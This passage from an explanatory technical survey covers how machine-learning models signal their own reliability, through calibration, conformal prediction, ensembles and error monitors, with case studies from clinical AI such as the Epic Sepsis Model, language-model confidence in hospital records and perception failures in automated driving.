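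For single models, the most effective correction was fitted to calibration data that included irrelevant pictures of textures, about one for every ten real cases. These pictures train the correction to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But this often made calibration worse on familiar cases and, with ensembles, after a shift as well. A hospital therefore has to decide how much accuracy in its everyday probabilities to give up for protection against a shift that may not happen.

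### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one answer and a score. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades. The common "split" version works like this:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each one an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
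4. For a new case, include every answer whose error score would be q or less.

With 99 labelled cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th-smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A lesion with probabilities of 84% for mole, 11% for melanoma and 4% for anything else gets the set "mole". One with 63%, 23% and 14% gets "mole or melanoma".

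The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, but a bad model needs larger sets. The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but patients from before and after a shift generally aren't.

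The 90% is an average over patients. If the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for nine tenths of patients and only 45% of the time for the rest, the average is still 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

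In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden groups in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. With a single calibration for all patients, one forecasting model met its 90% coverage target overall but covered only 82.5% of visits by the most severely impaired patients. Coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups with high genetic risk or severe disease, but was on target on average in groups defined by age, sex, education or race.

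Calibrating each group separately can make things worse if the group is small. With five labelled patients, expected coverage can't exceed 5/6, or 83%, unless the method returns an unlimited range. Reaching 95% takes at least 19 patients. With separate calibration and a 95% target, coverage was only 58% for people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

Zhong and colleagues report that high-risk groups fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 to the single calibration, but their results table suggests that the count also includes failures of separate calibration. Their repair pools labelled cases from several rounds of training and prevents a group's range from becoming too narrow. It brought the most impaired patients up to 90%, but its ranges were about twice as wide as the standard ones.

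A change in the mix of patients can also break the average guarantee. If the group with 45% coverage grew from a tenth of patients to half, overall coverage would fall to 70%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes reweighting the labelled cases to match the new mix, which depends on assumptions in the same way as importance weighting.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a kidney-disease model's coverage fell from 97% to 22% on a different population, against a target of 90%. Measuring coverage requires the patients' true diagnoses, so an operator without them would not get the immediate warning that the paper suggests such a drop provides. The operator would mainly notice that one of the models returned a single answer for every patient, which looks like certainty.

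### Confident and wrong

Softmax confidence can increase as an input moves away from the training data, even though there is less evidence that the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and the logits differ by 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. If an unusual input produces features three times as large, the difference grows to about 6 and the confidence to 99.8%.

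Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its training categories from everything else. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In tests of 14 models, the researchers set thresholds for confidence-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

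Distance measures can fail for the same reason. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task had never required the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Training a network to be unsure about examples of odd inputs made it better at detecting such inputs on most of the benchmarks tested, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on ordinary images whose style or quality had changed. A new scanner can change images in this way, so a hospital that has just bought one might prefer a network trained without these examples.

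Mistakes on familiar-looking inputs can be even harder to catch. Suppose that doctors in the training hospital photographed suspicious lesions next to a ruler, and a network learned to treat rulers as evidence of melanoma. At a clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph, the network would classify a harmless mole as melanoma with high confidence. Measuring distance wouldn't expose the mistake, because the mole's features would lie close to those of real melanomas. Rotating the photograph would leave the ruler in it, so the answer wouldn't change. Retrained networks would learn the same shortcut, so they would agree. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch a case that looks typical of the wrong category.

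### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble captures only part of the possible error. For a numerical forecast, the average squared error is

noise + (average forecast − true average)² + variance of the forecasts.

Disagreement among networks estimates how much their predictions vary, so it can miss an error they all share. If the true value is 20 and five networks forecast between 9 and 11, their spread suggests an error of about 1, but the real error is about 10.

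Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data whose true pattern they knew. In one region, the pattern curved sharply and the data had almost no noise. All the networks in a deep ensemble smoothed over the curve in much the same way, so their predictions agreed, and their estimates of the noise in the data included their shared error. Someone who trusted the split between noise and lack of knowledge would have wrongly concluded that more data couldn't help there.

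Ensembles are often less varied than they appear. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a model of robot motion whose five members each shared 89% of their parameters with all the others, so their disagreement couldn't reflect any uncertainty that the shared part failed to capture. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model also tend to be too similar, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025). Roschewitz and colleagues combined networks that started from different foundation models, which may be one reason their ensembles worked well.

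Even separate models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

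*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) takes a more favourable view of ensembles. It finds that randomness in training seems to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty it studied, and that ensembles capture this part. This would help explain why ensembles do well in comparisons. However, ensembles don't protect against a mistake that every training run makes.

### Can a separate monitor do better?

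A monitor built from the same data and features as the model can find some mistakes that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. SelfChecker, for example, compares the activations in several of the model's layers with those of training cases from each category. It raises an alarm if most of these layers indicate a different answer from the final one. This can work because a network's last layers sometimes change a correct intermediate result to a wrong one.

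SelfChecker's developers reported that it raised alarms for 61% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones on popular image collections. At those rates, about three quarters of the alarms for a model that is 90% accurate would be for wrong answers. But *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reports difficulty reproducing the results of SelfChecker and another monitor, and even more difficulty running the monitors on other models and data. It also notes that such monitors apply mainly to inputs that resemble the training data.

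If a monitor finds many extra mistakes, the model was not using all the useful information in its own features. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot argue that when no additional predictor can identify a model's mistakes better than its confidence does, ranking predictions by confidence is already close to optimal. A monitor is therefore most useful for a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, and developers could also use what the monitor learned to improve the model.

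The monitor can't recover information that the features have lost. If a melanoma and a mole produce identical features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. Li, Lu and colleagues tried to measure this limit by training a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, with labels saying which was which. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult collection was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but their classifier could only draw a flat boundary, so a more flexible one might do better. A monitor that also uses earlier layers or the original image has more information.

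More flexibility wouldn't solve the ruler problem, because rulers are associated with melanoma in the training photographs. A monitor trained on those photographs wouldn't learn to flag predictions based on the ruler. The developers would need photographs of harmless moles with rulers, or a dermatologist who looks at the lesion instead of the ruler.

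## Where does clinical AI need self-assessment, and how well does it work?

A dermatologist can catch the ruler mistake only if the clinic shows them the photograph. The importance of a model's own reliability signal therefore depends on who else sees the case. The table sorts five common uses, starting with the one where a person is most likely to notice a mistake.

| Use | Ground truth | When it arrives | Who could catch a mistake |
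|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining an organ or lesion | An expert's outline | Only if an expert draws one | The specialist who uses the outline |
| Reading an image alongside a doctor | Biopsy, surgery or follow-up | Days after a biopsy, otherwise months or years | The doctor, before the report is final |
| Deciding which scans a doctor reads first | The doctor's reading | Minutes to hours | The doctor, but only after the delay |
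| Warning that a patient may fall ill | Whether the patient does | Hours to weeks | Ward staff, if they spot the illness themselves |
| Output that takes effect without review | As for the other uses | Often never | Nobody in time |

The same program can belong in different rows, depending on how it is used. A specialist normally checks an outline before using it to plan radiotherapy, but researchers who use a program to outline the heart on tens of thousands of scans can't check every outline.

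*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) proposes a traffic-light scheme for matching oversight to risk. Risk alerts, diagnostic suggestions and image prioritisation are yellow, meaning they require local validation and human review. Autonomous diagnosis and unsupervised triage are red, meaning hospitals should avoid them without formal evidence and governance.

How well human review protects patients varies across the yellow group. A doctor who reads every scan can notice both false alarms and missed findings. If a triage tool misses bleeding on a head scan, a radiologist will still read that scan, but only after the scans that moved ahead of it, and the delay may harm the patient. A ward team that reviews alerts can notice false alarms but not missed cases, because a patient the model missed never triggers an alert.

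### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the alerts, 843, or 12%, were correct. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of those cases, so the model raised 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

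The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies with about 923,000 cases and got 0.65.

Epic disputed the Michigan result, arguing in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would reduce false positives. It would, but it would also miss more sepsis. The two sides also used different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but calls its definition, which relies on billing codes, imprecise.

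A hospital could have told from the number of alerts that most of them were false. If 7% of patients have sepsis and 18% trigger alerts, at most 37% of the alerts can be right. But a model could produce the same counts whether it caught every case or none, so finding out that this one missed two thirds of cases required labels showing which patients had sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version had used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The new version uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

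In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version of the model. The researchers set each site's threshold so that alerts caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
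|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon and not at the other two sites, even though each hospital had tuned the model to its own patients. So a hospital can't copy another's threshold, and it needs labels to set its own.

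The AUROCs also depend on what counts as a prediction. Here, the model gets credit if a patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were right.

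The last row of the table shows the effect of a simple form of abstention. Epic recommends discarding scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The rule is sensible, and a program can apply it without labels, but it withholds the score from some of the patients who fall ill soonest. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model had produced a usable score.

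### Why clinical labels mislead

Comparing a deployed model's predictions with patient outcomes can give a wrong estimate of its accuracy, even if the records are complete. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure unless someone intervenes. A model raises alerts for 150 patients, including 60 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 40%.

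Doctors treat all 150, which prevents 30 of the 60 events. The hospital then counts 30 events among patients with alerts and 40 among the rest, so the model appears to have got worse although it has not changed.

Suppose the model instead looks for a disease that only a biopsy can confirm, with the same numbers. Doctors biopsy all 150 flagged patients but only a random tenth of the other 850. They find 60 cases among the flagged patients and about 4 of the 40 cases among the rest.

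| | True value | After preventive treatment | After selective testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases with an alert | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Known cases without an alert | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 94% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 40% |

So treatment makes the model look worse than it is, and selective testing makes it look better.

Verification bias, which selective testing causes, is easy to correct if the hospital randomly chose which unflagged patients to test. Each of the 4 cases then counts as 10, which restores the missing 36. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* offers software for this kind of correction. In practice, doctors seldom choose patients at random. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, notes that most studies had confirmed diagnoses only for lumps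 that surgeons removed. Patients with harmless-looking lumps didn't have surgery, and weighting can't fully correct for a group with no confirmed diagnoses.

Treatment is harder to correct for, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, start from E, the change in the event rate that the model causes by prompting treatment. They show that

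true precision = observed precision − E / (share of patients with an alert).

In the example, the event rate fell from 10% to 7%, so E is −0.03. The corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.03/0.15 = 0.40, which is the true value. The estimate of E is the treatment's effect times the share of patients who get it after the model's introduction, minus the same product from before. If nobody had the treatment before, 15% have it now, and it lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, E is −0.20 × 0.15 = −0.03.

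In simulations, the correction recovered the true values. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and uncorrected precision by about 65%. The correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from hospital records because doctors treat sicker patients more often. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

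*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that leaving out the treated patients generally biases the result too. A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and check the model on them, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may endanger those patients once alerts are part of normal care.

A sepsis alert can help create the label used to judge its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and give antibiotics, a doubtful case can be counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. But sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, and all four sites had already been using alerts from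 the old one.

A good AUROC after deployment can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that used to give everyone radiotherapy and now reserves it for patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond better to the treatment.

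Suppose that 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive with or without radiotherapy, while 50 of 100 patients with fast tumours survive with it and 30 without. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast tumours, 20 more of them die, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

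A self-check fitted to distorted labels has the same fault. In the blood-pressure example, a monitor would learn from the hospital's records that patients with alerts have a 20% risk. If doctors trusted this figure and stopped treating those patients, the risk would return to 40%.

### Temporary labels

When labels for new patients are missing altogether, one option is to invent some and see how well they work. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *SUDO*, do this for groups of cases with similar scores. For example, a skin model might give 200 new lesions a probability of cancer between 40% and 50%:

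1. Label all 200 as cancer and train a small classifier to separate them from harmless lesions in the old training data.
2. Label the same 200 as harmless and train a second classifier to separate them from old cancers.
3. Test both classifiers on old cases with known diagnoses.

If most of the 200 are cancers, the first classifier does well because it learns a real difference, while the second does badly because it has to separate cancers from other cancers. If the 200 are an even mixture, neither has much of an advantage. A large performance gap therefore suggests that most of the group has the same diagnosis, and a small gap suggests that a doctor should review the group.

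The team tested this on two skin models. Their AUROCs had been 0.88 and 0.92 on their original data but fell to 0.56 and 0.67 on 656 images of more varied patients. Across ten score intervals, the gap had correlations of 0.84 and 0.76 (ignoring the sign) with the actual share of cancers. The correlation was 0.79 for tissue images from a hospital not involved in training, and 0.95 for notes on cancer patients' general health, though the notes involved no distribution shift.

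A high correlation means that SUDO puts the intervals in roughly the right order. SUDO doesn't give an accuracy, and it applies to a group rather than a patient. A group in which 90% of lesions are harmless would look reliable, but one lesion in ten would still be cancer. SUDO also ranked the two skin models correctly, but random guessing would have a 50% chance of doing the same. Its values were 0.60 for patients with light skin and 0.58 for patients with dark skin. Predictions were indeed better for light skin when compared with the true labels, but a difference that small is weak evidence of bias without an estimate of its uncertainty.

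SUDO still depends on having old labels that continue to apply. In simulations, its correlation with the truth fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when the team randomly flipped half of the test set's labels. It also became unreliable when they drastically changed how the two classes related to each other, as a revised disease definition might.

### Checking outlines without an expert's outline

Reverse classification accuracy applies a similar idea to outlines. It treats the model's outline of a new scan as correct and uses it to build a second program, which outlines old scans that experts have already outlined. The new outline was probably good if the second program does well on at least one old scan, and probably bad if it fails on all of them. The program's closest match to an expert outline gives an estimate of the new outline's quality.

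This can raise a false alarm when a patient's anatomy is unusual, because even a perfect outline of a malformed heart may be a poor guide to outlining normal hearts. The old scans therefore need to include patients with unusual anatomy.

Simple rules can catch gross errors more easily. For example, a program can check the volume of an outlined liver and whether it is in one piece. Such rules work for organs, which are in roughly the same place in every patient, but they are less suited to lesions, which can appear in almost any number, size and position.

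Small lesions are also harder because of how the overlap score works. For an outline A and the expert's outline B, the score is

2 × (area in both) / (area of A + area of B).

An outline that misses 10 pixels scores 99.7% on a heart region of 2,000 pixels but 67% on a 20-pixel lesion. Small errors in the quality check therefore matter much more for small lesions. This may partly explain why MOVAL's overlap estimates were so much worse for brain lesions than for the prostate. If the model misses a lesion completely, there is no outline to check.

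### Monitoring a commercial tool

Many of these methods need the model's internal activations or its training data, and a hospital that buys software often has neither. It can still record the software's scores. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* because cancer diagnoses arrive too late to help with monitoring. Their employer, Therapixel, makes the tool, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10.

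Researchers collected 36,581 mammogram results from four US centres and compared how often each score occurred with how often it had occurred in a test before release. The correlation over the whole period was at least 0.975 at every centre. To see whether the check could detect a fault, they compared each centre's scores with reference scores from another manufacturer's machines. Correlations dropped to between 0.36 and 0.83, below the alarm threshold of 0.95. A standard significance test detected only two of the four mismatches.

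Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the tool behaved as expected, but one centre had a monthly correlation of 0.923, which would count as a deviation under their own rule. More importantly, the check can't show that the tool still finds cancer. Cancer is rare in screening, and if the tool swapped the scores of every woman with cancer and an equal number of healthy women, the total for each score would not change. The check is useful for detecting a wrong software version or an unsupported machine.

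Comparing a clinical AI model with other models gives information about its reliability for individual patients. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes an ensembled monitoring model, a group of models that runs alongside the main one. For each scan, it indicates whether the radiologist should have increased, similar or decreased confidence in the main model's output. The radiologist can then go ahead, look more closely or ask for a second opinion. The group is a weak external check at best, as is any second model that sees the same image.

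Stanford HAI raises the problem of false alarms, which can add to radiologists' workload and reduce their trust in the software. How common they are depends on the main tool as well as the monitor. For example, if a tool is wrong on 80 of 1,000 head scans, and a monitor flags 60 of those mistakes and 140 correct results, 30% of the monitor's alarms are right. If the hospital buys a better tool that is wrong on only 20 scans, and the monitor flags the same proportions of mistakes and correct results, it flags 15 mistakes and about 149 correct results. Only 9% of its alarms are then right, although the monitor is no worse.

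### Language models

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence without asking the model to state it in words or numbers. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a system works through a hospital case and proposes a diagnosis. The model then answers whether this was the patient's main diagnosis, and the probability of its answer serves as the confidence score. The study compares this score with how closely five separate answers to the same case agree.

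It also tests whether confidence changes with the evidence. The researchers reran the cases with the patient's history removed, and again with the confirming test results changed to normal. A useful confidence score should drop both times. A hospital could run this test without knowing any of the true diagnoses, though a score that passes could still be too high.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison among these studies, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to search the record and either answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Every system answered yes or no to undecidable cases more often than it withheld such an answer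 from decidable ones.

The reference answers also came mostly from AI. Three models judged each case using the full marking criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases where the models gave three different verdicts. They also checked a sample of the other cases, and agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of 24 split ones. If those rates hold for all 750 cases, about 46 of the reference answers, or 6%, are wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves and could have missed evidence that all three models overlooked.

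In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested on the same cases whether a system's stated confidence could be used to decide which answers a person should review. They chose a confidence threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They aimed for the system and its reviewers together to be right at least 76% of the time. The table shows five of the 16 systems.

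| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy on its most confident half | Cases sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |

Stated confidence tracks correctness only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.71 across all 16 systems. Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of the half of its answers it was most confident about and 61% of the other half. More accurate systems were no better at ranking their own answers by likely correctness. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence was less informative.

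Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values across all the cases. To allow for chance, the researchers chose thresholds that beat the 76% target by five points on the first half of the cases. None of Gemini-3.1-Pro's few possible thresholds did, so every case had to be reviewed. Asking a model for a confidence number can fail this way in practice because a threshold can't separate cases with the same score.

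The combined accuracy depends heavily on the reviewers, and the study didn't test any. It assumed that they would be right 90% of the time:

combined accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × 0.9).

For Sonnet 5, this gives 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%. About 43 of the 264 answers accepted without review were wrong.

The 90% figure for reviewer accuracy looks high. Two clinicians who independently judged the same 25 cases for *CliniCARE-Bench* agreed on only 80% of them, and a confidence threshold is meant to send reviewers the harder cases. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, three of the 15 systems that met the target would miss it.

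The study also reports that every system would need people to review more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. This result follows largely from the method. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% required 90% on the first half of the cases, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve. Sonnet 5 had already reached an estimated 86% with people reviewing less than a third of its cases.

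### Do clinicians act well on uncertainty?

A warning from any of these methods helps only if a reviewer responds to it correctly. The evidence on whether reviewers do is mostly indirect, because studies have usually tested how people use a model's answer rather than its confidence.

A meta-analysis of 106 studies, which Chatrath and colleagues cite in *READY or Not*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who could consult a language model diagnosed cases no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. The doctors evidently didn't follow the model often enough when it was right. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had the opposite problem and followed wrong suggestions. Good information about the AI's confidence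 could in principle help with both problems.

Frequent alarms make staff less likely to respond carefully. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a nurse at 2 a.m. whose patient looks well but has just triggered a third sepsis alert in one shift. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. Adding a confidence signal to the alerts would help if it let staff safely ignore some of them, but would make things worse if it were just another number on the screen.

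A monitor can even increase the number of mistakes that reach patients. Suppose the earlier tool is wrong on 80 of 1,000 head scans, and radiologists normally catch half of its mistakes, or 40. Suppose also that with a monitor, they look harder at flagged scans and catch 80% of the mistakes there, but relax on the others and catch only 10%. If the monitor flags 60 of the 80 mistakes, they catch 48 + 2 = 50. If it flags only 40, they catch 32 + 4 = 36, fewer than the 40 they would catch without it.

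The percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones by having radiologists read the same old scans with and without the monitor. Few hospitals have published a study like this. In the review by El Arab and colleagues, most of the evidence on live monitoring came from radiology, and monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a specific response, such as a procedure for correcting the model. For a single scan, the equivalent response is to get a second opinion, which requires an available colleague.

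## How can a driving system notice that its perception is failing?

A radiologist can wait for a colleague's answer, but a car keeps moving while anyone decides what to do. The methods for ranking predictions also can't help when the software misses a pedestrian, because there is no prediction to rank. Even after an alarm, braking takes distance and a human driver needs time to take over.

### Fourteen missed frames

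Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how quickly missed detections can lead to a crash. In their example, a car drives at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, produces 10 frames per second. An object detector finds the cars in each frame, and a tracker links the results over time. If the detector misses the stopped car in a few frames, the tracker fills in its expected position and the approaching car keeps braking. After nine misses in a row, the tracker drops the stopped car and the software treats the road as clear. In the worst case, the car then accelerates, and five more misses lead to a crash.

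At 10 frames per second, the system loses the track after 0.9 seconds and the chance of stopping 0.5 seconds later, at 1.4 seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses the same timing for a camera-based detector.

The five frames come from a stopping-distance calculation. In the worst case, the approaching car stops braking 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when it has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it then accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 34 km/h and has 15.5 metres left. At the study's emergency braking rate of 2.86 m/s², it needs 15.4 metres to stop (v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate). An ordinary car on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard, so it would have more time.

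If a detector misses the stopped car in one frame in ten and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in any given nine frames in a row is one in a billion. But Salay and colleagues point out that misses can share a cause. If the car's surface reflects laser light badly, the problem recurs in every frame.

Briefly losing sight of an object can be dangerous even if the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway drives in which the car in front disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car in front had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

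### Who has to react?

With driver assistance, a human supervises and must take over when the system fails. An attentive driver is an external check and may see the stopped car that the software missed. A driver who has stopped watching must first look up and understand the scene, and 1.4 seconds is probably not enough time.

A driverless car has to slow down, pull over or stop by itself when its perception fails. Nobody in the car can overrule a false alarm, and a needless stop in fast traffic can cause a crash. A driverless car therefore needs a monitor that catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms than a car with a human driver does, and it is hard to achieve both.

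### The operational design domain in practice

Engineers can avoid some failures by keeping the car out of conditions in which they expect its perception to fail. The conditions in which the car is designed to drive are its operational design domain, which in practice is a list of rules. The international standard ISO 34503 describes a format for rules that include or exclude particular conditions.

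Salvi and colleagues derived such rules from data. They ran a camera detector on images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage, and recorded where it missed objects. A program then sorted the images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast, and classed the detector as unreliable in two of them.

The resulting rules allow clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather, on city streets and highways, by day and by night. They exclude some very dark city streets on clear nights and some city streets on overcast days. Few engineers would have guessed that the rules would allow snow but exclude some overcast days. The rules are fragile because each exclusion uses the brightness and contrast of a single representative image.

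Even within these limits, the detector missed at least one object in roughly four images in ten. Salvi and colleagues also used the groups to build a monitor that raises an alarm in bad conditions, but the monitor flagged only about 4% of the images with a miss. The detector hazardously missed a car ahead in about half a percent of images, or roughly a dozen, and the monitor flagged none of them. A neural network that used the same descriptions flagged most of them, but it raised false alarms on 77% of images. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that the new monitor increases safety more than its rivals do.

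Weather and brightness help a driving system judge how reliable its detector is in the current conditions, but they evidently carry little information about whether the detector has missed a particular car. The system needs some other signal for that.

Another way to judge conditions is to measure in advance how much they harm the model. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, start with clean photographs of road signs and add artificial haze and blur. For haze, each pixel x becomes

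(1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength. Five strengths of haze and five of blur give 25 versions of the collection. The team measures a sign classifier's accuracy on each version and converts it into a safety level, such as normal operation above 90% and an emergency stop below 20%. A second network then learns to recognise the level from an image.

Every image in a version gets the same level, so the network learns to estimate how degraded an image is, but not whether the classifier misread that particular sign. Artificial haze may also differ from real fog, just as artificially altered brain scans were a misleading test of MOVAL's accuracy on new scanners. Tesla's degradation detection, which is meant to detect when glare or fog impairs the cameras, also assesses viewing conditions rather than individual errors.

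### Training a monitor on the detector's misses

To judge a single frame, a monitor can use the activations that the detector produced for it. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built one for camera images in a way that is typical of the field:

1. Train the detector on driving images, then freeze it so that it no longer changes.
2. Run it on labelled images that it didn't train on, and save its activations.
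3. Compare its boxes with the true ones. A detection counts as correct if it has the right category and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. If any true object has no match, mark the whole frame as an error.
4. Train a small network to predict these marks from the activations.
5. Choose the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and test the monitor on labelled images that neither network trained on.

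The images in step 2 have to be new to the detector because it makes fewer mistakes on its training images. A monitor trained on those images would have too few misses to learn from, and those misses might be unusual.

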